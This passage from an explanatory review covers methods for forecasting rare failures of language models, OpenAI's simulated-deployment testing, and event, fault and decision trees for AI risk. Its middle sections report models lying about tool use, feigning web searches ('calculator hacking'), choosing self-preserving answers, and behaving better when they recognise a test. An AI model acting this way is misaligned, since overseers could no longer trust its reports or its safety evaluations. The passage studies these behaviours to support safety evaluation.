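where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and S(x) is almost equal to ε, so ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. If the fitted line is ln S = aψ + b, setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The slope a is negative, so the score rises steadily with the logarithm of n.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth worst has 1 in 100 million, and the fitted line passes through both. The rest follows from the line:

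| Share of queries | Failure probability they reach | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 queries would be likely to fail in an ordinary test, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about one time in ten. This forecast is sensitive to the few points used to fit the line. If the tenth-worst query had a failure probability of 1 in a million instead, the line would rise more slowly, and the worst of 100,000 queries would be forecast to fail 1.7% of the time.

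Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest failure probability among n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. The researchers forecast it with a small Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random percentile for each future query and look up the failure probability at that percentile, using the test data for ordinary queries and the fitted line for extreme ones.

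### How accurate is the extrapolation?

In the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one fixed sentence containing a key fact. They then treated a small part of the requests as the test set and a much larger part as real use.

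Forecasts of the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries, each made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Each topic had 100,000 queries, enough for only one such forecast per model, so the 86% comes from at most 76 forecasts across the four models.

Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to, because the method gives no margin of error.

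The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. That is better than it sounds. Even if the tester knew exactly which level one query in n exceeds, the worst of n queries would exceed it 63% of the time. The fitted lines therefore tend to run too high, which is the safer direction. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave underestimates 72% of the time. It also had larger errors on all three quantities:

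| Quantity | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |

Much of the remaining error comes from which queries happen to end up in the top ten. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many test sets, the typical error fell from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4.

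Another experiment used a more realistic measure of failure, sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a key term. The typical error in worst-query risk was only a factor of 1.5, but this task was easier, with at most 10,000 queries to forecast and much higher failure probabilities. A further experiment varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method.

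Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes forecasting the risk from millions of queries after testing a few thousand, but the experiments covered at most 500,000. The test queries and the "real" queries also came from the same generator. In actual use, people may ask about things that no tester thought of, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study such shifts.

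### Unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They took their 7,725 reworded harmful queries, put a random 30% in a test set, and forecast the risk from the remaining 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

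1 − F(τ)^n

The forecasts matched the results on the unseen queries well at several values of τ.

This is a much weaker test than forecasting real use. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the forecast needed little extrapolation. The queries were also all rewordings of 309 originals, with 25 rewordings of each. With a random split, the chance that all 25 rewordings of one original land in the unseen set is about 0.01%, so almost every unseen query had rewordings of the same original in the test set. The result shows that a sample of rewordings can predict the risk from further rewordings, which is useful because a single wording is a poor guide, but it provides little evidence about new topics.

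### When counting needs less data

Ahn and colleagues give a reason to distrust extrapolation in general. They studied how many samples it takes to estimate a tail probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence, by fitting the generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory recommends for the far end of heavy-tailed data. For probabilities of around one in a million or larger, fitting took more samples than counting the tail events directly, even when the data really did follow that distribution. With data from another heavy-tailed distribution, over a billion samples weren't enough for the fit to estimate a probability of about one in a million that accurately, at any of the starting points they tried for the tail.

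These figures don't apply directly to Jones's method. A generalised Pareto distribution has a parameter for how heavy the tail is, and estimating it takes a lot of data. Jones and colleagues skip this step by assuming that the tail of the scores falls exponentially, as it does for a Gumbel distribution. If the data are known to be exponential, estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes only about 150,000 samples by Ahn's formula, compared with 1.1 billion by counting. Jones and colleagues also aim to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, rather than 10%. A developer with 900 test queries couldn't use counting anyway to estimate the probability of something that happens once in 90,000.

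Assuming the shape of a tail saves data only if the assumption is right. Ahn and colleagues describe a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A bell curve fitted to it gives a chance of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a chance about 1,000 times higher. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel distribution mainly by analogy with how language models improve during training, and leave testing it against the other two distributions to later work.

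Even if the tail is exponential, a slope estimated from only ten points has a relative error of about 1/√10, or 32%. For events 100 times rarer than those in the test, this alone gives an error of about a factor of 4 (100^0.32).

### Replaying real conversations

The extrapolation methods so far use queries written by AI models. OpenAI uses real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

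1. Choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the AI grader, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
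5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

For example, if the grader flags 25 of 100,000 simulated responses for hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The method does not extrapolate, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the simulation resembles real use.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, excluding business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories of misbehaviour include forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and misaligned actions, such as lying about the results of a web search.

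Because the same grader produces the forecast and the result, its mistakes may largely cancel out when the two are compared. A good forecast therefore shows that the team can predict how often the grader will flag misbehavior, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

### What the registered tests found

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. They predicted that the simulation would beat each of two simpler forecasts. One assumes that every misbehaviour rate stays the same as for the previous model. The other, available for nine categories, uses OpenAI's usual test of "challenging prompts", real prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses.

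The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release but before looking at the results, they replaced them with forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the results, they found and corrected errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts. The table shows the p-value at each stage. This is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better.

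| Simulation compared with | Forecasts made before release | Revised forecasts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rates | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Challenging prompts | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did better than challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues say the final figure of 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts made before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

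An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as predicted. This finding assumes that the audit detects any misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Even then, a misbehaviour just below that limit could occur about 4,000 times a day in a system that answers 143 million queries a day.

The results look better for large changes. Among the forbidden-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the simulation's five additional correct predictions concern extremist content. The challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of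 10 and challenging prompts in 7 of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

### A forecast 21 times too low

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some were much worse, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

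| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lies about tools tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. A forecast that assumed the old rate would have been far too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, and assuming the old rate would have been much more accurate.

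To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were the original ones, any large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of most of the largest errors, including this one. They suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

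The remaining factor, changes in what users ask, mattered less between these releases because the models were closely related and people used them in similar ways. The team warns that a model with major new abilities could attract very different requests. In many categories, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between models.

The forecasts for rare categories rest on very few cases. If the simulation used all the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2, the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism came from about two flagged responses. Rare categories also hardly affected the registered comparison with the old rates, in which fabricated facts and lies about tools each moved the total score about 70 times as much as extremism did. A method could therefore score well while forecasting the rarest misbehaviour badly.

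The automated search for new misbehaviour has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the search on a simulation of that release. It was the only new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT conversations during this period, and it was fairly common, so this success is little evidence that the search can find rare ones.

### Simulating the tools

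Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

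Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the tested model issues a command, the second model writes a plausible result. It can consult four sources:

- the original conversation, so that the same command gets the same result
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past commands and their results
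- network services that it can read but not change

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. Another AI model saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

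This is good evidence that the simulated results look right to that judge, which was based on GPT-5.4. A more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses. For forecasting, a better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

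### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had newer models write the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

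Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at more models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Given these conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote them before the behaviour existed. But in the six categories most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat is a poor substitute for long tasks that involve tools, since most of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting.

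Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In Williams's data, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without the chain of thought, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Access may matter more for failures that depend on what the model intended. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large without it.

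### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens any forecast from simulated use, because a model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. Suppose the model fails at rate p when it believes the situation is real and at rate p′ when it thinks it's a test. If it recognises a share s of the tests, the measured rate is

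(1 − s)p + sp′

If it never fails when it suspects a test and recognises 99% of them, the measured rate is a hundredth of the real one.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks for harmful aims or behaviour. They also searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its developers oversee the model.

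| Conversations | Classified as a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model could barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. When asked, it identified nearly all the artificial tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

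This is the strongest argument for replaying real use, but the measurements cover a favourable case. GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, so the earlier responses were in its own style. In a real forecast, those responses come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference. The average rate of suspicion may also be the wrong measure for rare severe failures. Forecasting those depends on whether the model becomes suspicious in the few conversations where it would otherwise fail, and these may look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

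Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its own models behaving differently in some scenarios when they recognised a test. The company also says that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. A model that rarely says it suspects a test may therefore suspect one more often than it says.

The measurements may become less reliable, since two of the three depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. These tests indicate that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill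 and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

### One failure in 10 million conversations

Even a perfectly realistic replay can measure only failures that are common enough to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, as in importance sampling. Replayed conversations could also serve as test queries for Jones's extrapolation, but the developer would then need a failure probability for each one, not just a single response. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on a new ability that nobody tried to use in the old conversations.

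Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

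## How do event trees and decision trees turn a failure into an estimate of harm and a choice?

A failure rate doesn't show how much harm the failures do. Most of the payment approver's wrong releases might cost the bank little because someone notices in time and recalls the money, but a rare one might reveal a weakness that criminals then use thousands of times. To estimate the harm, an analyst lists the possible sequences of events after a failure and gives each a probability and a loss.

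Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the complete list of answers, written as triplets (s, p, x) of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The nuclear industry uses this definition widely, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

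TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives another common definition, probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading because it equates rare disasters with frequent small losses. Under this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1,000 both count as a risk of $1,000.

No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for everything the analyst hasn't thought of, and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This works better for old technologies than for new ones because they have longer records. Three years without such an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness can't count against any one option, since the analysis of every option has the same gap. But the gap is probably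 larger for a new AI system than for clerks who have done the same job for decades.

### From a wrong release to a billion-dollar loss

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Suppose bank staff review each day's payments in the evening and miss 5% of the approver's wrong releases. When they miss one, there is a 1% chance that the loss spreads, meaning criminals repeat the trick until the bank has lost $1 billion. To keep the tree small, each path has a single loss amount instead of the lognormal distribution used earlier.

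| What follows a wrong release | Probability | Times a year | Loss | Times a year that a loss is at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check catches it | 0.95 | 1.9 | $50,000 | 2 |
| The check misses it, but the loss doesn't spread | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | 0.099 | $2 million | 0.1 |
| The check misses it and the loss spreads | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 0.001 | $1 billion | 0.001 |

To get the probability of a path, multiply the probabilities of the events along it. Each is conditional on the earlier events, so the 1% is the chance that the mistake spreads once the check has missed it. Multiplying the path's probability by two wrong releases a year gives its frequency.

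Probabilities add across paths, because a wrong release can follow only one of them. The bank should therefore expect 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.1 losses of at least $2 million a year, or one every ten years. The last column gives these running totals, starting from the worst path, and forms a simple exceedance curve. For an event as rare as the billion-dollar loss, a frequency of 0.001 a year is practically the same as a yearly probability of 0.1%.

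The expected loss is about $1.3 million a year. The worst path accounts for $1 million of that, although only one in 2,000 wrong releases follows it.

A fault tree works back from a bad outcome to the combinations of causes that produce it. For the billion-dollar loss, three things must all happen: a wrong release, a missed check and a spreading loss. Engineers join such causes with an AND gate and multiply their probabilities. The check itself can fail in two ways. A clerk overlooks the payment 4% of the time, and 1% of the time the alert never reaches the clerk. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them, and the probabilities add up to 5%. (The exact figure is 4.96%, because the sum counts cases with both failures twice.)

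The smallest combinations of causes that produce the outcome are its minimal cut sets. This tree has two:

- a wrong release, an inattentive clerk and a spreading loss: 2 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0008 times a year
- a wrong release, a lost alert and a spreading loss: 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year

They add up to 0.001, the same as in the event tree. They also show where to spend money. Halving the clerks' mistakes would cut the frequency of the disaster by 40%, while halving lost alerts would cut it by only 10%.

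Nuclear engineers use event trees and fault trees together, as Touzet and colleagues describe. Event trees map the possible accident sequences, and fault trees supply the probability that each safety system fails. In both, multiplying the individual failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and a common cause can make a joint failure far more likely.

### Ranges instead of fixed numbers

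The bank doesn't know any of these probabilities exactly. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each fixed number with an input distribution. Suppose the analyst keeps the same medians, uses lognormal distributions, and is 90% confident of these ranges:

- 1 to 4 wrong releases a year
- a 2.5% to 10% chance that the check misses one
- a 0.1% to 10% chance that a missed one spreads

Multiplying the three draws in each run gives a yearly frequency for the billion-dollar loss. The median is still 0.1%, and 90% of the results lie between about 0.008% and 1.2%. But the average is about 0.3%, three times the figure from the fixed numbers, because a few runs with a high chance of spreading pull it up. The expected loss depends on this average, so an analyst who multiplies the three best guesses would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of three.

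The chance of spreading accounts for about 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the simulated result, so better data on the other two inputs would hardly narrow the range.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to AI misuse. Experts give a most likely value and a range for the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the success rate of each step and the damage. The method fits distributions to these estimates and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation.

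### What a Bayesian network adds

An event tree with twenty yes-or-no questions can have more than a million paths. A Bayesian network can represent the same questions more compactly. It is a graph in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences, and each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its direct influences. If no variable has more than three direct influences, a network of twenty yes-or-no variables needs at most 160 probabilities.

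A network also makes it easy to update an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose organised gangs are behind 2% of the wrong releases that the check misses. If a gang is involved, the loss spreads 45% of the time, and otherwise 0.1% of the time, which averages out at 1% as before. The bank now learns that the money went to an account opened the same week. This is true of 60% of gang cases and 3% of others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a gang is involved rises to

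(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29%

The probability that the loss will spread also rises, from 1% to 13%, which may justify stopping all similar payments immediately.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for deciding when an AI model poses an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A network could combine test scores, the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards, and reports of real attacks, then update the risk estimate as more evidence arrives. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. The arrows are also assumptions, and if the analyst leaves out a real influence, evidence about the other variables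 will not reveal its effect.

### Should the bank automate?

A decision tree is an event tree that also contains choices and the value of each outcome. Suppose the bank hasn't yet installed the approver and can either automate its payment decisions or leave them to clerks. Automation saves $5 million a year, after subtracting the smaller losses, but has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $1 billion failure. We assume for now that this probability is known. We also give the option of using clerks a value of zero and assume it leads to no large failures.

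The analyst starts at the ends of the tree and works back. At each chance point, the possible results are averaged by probability, and at each choice the analyst keeps the option with the highest average. For automation, the average is

0.999 × $5 million + 0.001 × (−$995 million) = $4 million a year

Automation is therefore the better choice. It would stop being worthwhile at a failure probability of $5 million / $1 billion = 0.5%, the break-even probability. The bank only needs an estimate accurate enough to show whether the true probability is below 0.5%, because the choice is the same at 0.1% as at 0.3%.

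Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 1%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. The average probability is 0.19%, and the expected gain falls to $3.1 million. Automation is still the better choice on average, but if the true probability is 1%, the expected loss is $5 million a year.

If the bank could learn the true probability before choosing, it would automate in the good case and gain $4 million, and keep the clerks in the bad case and gain nothing. Its expected gain would be 0.9 × $4 million = $3.6 million a year. Without the information it expects $3.1 million, so the value of information is $0.5 million a year. Information has value only if it could change the choice. If the probability in the bad case were 0.4% instead of 1%, the bank would automate in both cases, and learning which case it was in would be worth nothing.

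With the wider distribution from the Monte Carlo example, the expected gain is about $1.8 million. The true probability has a 15% chance of being above the break-even point, and knowing it would be worth about $1.4 million a year.

These values assume perfect information, which no test provides. Suppose a test detects the bad case 80% of the time but gives a false alarm in 10% of good cases. If the bank cancels automation after every alarm, it avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $5 million = $400,000 but gives up an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × $4 million = $360,000. The test is worth only $40,000 a year. Cutting false alarms to 1% would raise its value to $364,000.

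Waiting for experience wouldn't help much either, because even in the bad case the bank has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. It could learn much faster by testing single branches of the tree, for example planting 1,000 fake wrong releases and counting how many the evening check misses.

### The branch that ruins the bank

The expected gain of $4 million a year is an average of two outcomes. The bank gains $5 million in 999 years out of 1,000 and loses $995 million in the other. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such loss is about 2%. A bank with $600 million of capital would not survive it, so it couldn't make up the loss with savings from later years.

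The bank's owners may also underestimate the harm, because they can lose at most $600 million. The remaining $400 million falls on customers, other banks or taxpayers. If the owners count only their own losses, the expected loss is $0.6 million a year and automation seems to be worth $4.4 million.

Economists often account for ruin by measuring outcomes in utility instead of money. Each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the last. A common choice of utility is the logarithm of total capital. By this measure, a bank with $1.2 billion should automate and a bank with $1 billion should not, although the expected gain in dollars is the same for both. Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce a risk curve to a single number in this way, but warn that doing so discards a great deal of information. They wonder whether it would be better to show decision-makers the curves for both options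 and ask them whether the safer one is worth its extra cost.

### Other ways to choose

Suppose the bank adds a third option, in which the approver handles only smaller payments. This option reduces the saving to $4 million and divides the probability of the disaster by ten.

| | Clerks | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if the failure probability is known | 0 | $3.9 million | $4.0 million |
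| Expected gain with a 10% chance that the failure probability is ten times higher | 0 | $3.8 million | $3.1 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years (probability known) | 0 | $6 million | $95 million |
| Chance of the disaster within 20 years (probability known) | 0 | 0.2% | 2% |

Full automation has a slightly higher expected gain than limited automation if the probability is known, but a clearly lower one if it isn't. Accounting for uncertainty often makes a cautious option look better.

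A **limit on probability** rules out any option whose chance of disaster is too high, however much it would save. With a limit of one in 5,000 a year, the bank could choose limited automation but not full automation. Such a limit is easy to state and enforce, but it doesn't account for the size of the loss, so the bank's options would be the same if the disaster cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion.

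**Expected shortfall** does depend on the size of the loss. For full automation, it would rise from $95 million to $195 million. But because it is an average, it too can hide the risk of ruin. A 1% chance of losing $95 million gives the same $95 million figure as full automation, although the bank could survive that loss.

**Refusing some outcomes outright** removes every option that could lead to them. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of trying to manage their risks. Taken literally, the rule would leave the bank with no options, because a clerk could also conceivably cause a billion-dollar loss. Kaplan and Garrick note that safeguards can make a risk small but never zero.

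Organisations that consider an outcome unacceptable usually require a design that prevents it. For example, the bank could build its payment system so that no more than $50 million can leave in a day without two directors' approval. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, requires evidence such as measurements and material tests. It doesn't accept probability estimates as proof because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and finance combine such fixed requirements with probability estimates.

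Kaplan and Garrick argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A 0.1% chance of disaster may be acceptable if the only alternative is worse, and unacceptable if a small expense would remove most of it. On this view, the bank should keep looking for options like limited automation before it debates how much risk to tolerate.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known limit on probability. US rules require any catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Such a condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Less severe conditions have looser limits, about one in 10 million per flight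 hour for "hazardous" ones and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British rules that followed. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit.

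Murray and colleagues convert the limit for a single failure condition to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. Over that time, one condition at the limit would cause an expected 0.09 catastrophes, and 100 such conditions would cause an expected nine. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

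With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

The FAA also tightened its rules on failures that nobody notices when they happen. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the previous rules allowed aircraft designs in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. For such pairs, the hidden failure may now have a probability of at most one in 1,000. Once it has occurred, the chance of the second failure must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The bank's lost alerts are a similar problem, because if the alert system fails unnoticed, every later wrong release goes unchecked until someone tests the system.

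An AI developer would find it hard to meet a limit like this. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft makers instead combine the known failure rates of separate parts in a fault tree, after checking that the parts fail independently. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Aviation has met a milder form of this problem with complex software. An advisory group warned in 1998 that the usual methods of analysis might be inadequate for such software, and the FAA and manufacturers have added strict controls on how these systems are designed and checked.

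### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code agrees to:

1. develop scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, such as large-scale cyberattacks
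2. model each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art"
3. estimate the probability and severity of the harm
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty
5. go ahead with the model only if it is

These steps resemble Kaplan and Garrick's three questions followed by a decision. Unlike the FAA, the Code sets no numerical limit. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria. It normally has to define risk tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that such capabilities are only a source of risk. In the bank's event tree, they would affect the probabilities on some branches, but the loss at the end would have to be estimated separately.

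The estimates may be numbers or scores such as "moderate", but nobody can compare "moderate" with a break-even probability of 0.5%.

The safety margin could make a large difference if companies applied it to numerical estimates. In the Monte Carlo example, the bank's median estimate of 0.1% is well below the break-even point, but the top of its 90% range is 1.2%. If the bank required the top of the range to be below 0.5%, it would have to reject full automation or gather better evidence about how losses spread.

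The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's modelling requirement is still unclear. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop report that the Code doesn't define risk modelling and that experts don't agree on what it means. Jan and Charbel (2025), in *a call for better risk modelling*, argue that even the state of the art has severe flaws.

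## What have scenario models of harm from advanced AI found?

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to quantify harm from advanced AI. Its researchers modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage from seven of them. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for yearly damage in one scenario of $9 million to $1.7 billion. Other researchers have multiplied the probabilities of a chain of premises to estimate how likely AI is to permanently disempower humanity, and their answers differ even more.

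### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI multiplies probabilities along a path, as in an event tree. What its method adds is a link between an AI model's test scores and the numbers in the tree. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In the cyber study, the lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations. The researchers keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
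2. Break each scenario into factors. For deliberate misuse there are four: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected yearly damage.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers don't use AI. This baseline comes from past records and case studies, and an outside expert reviews it.
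4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
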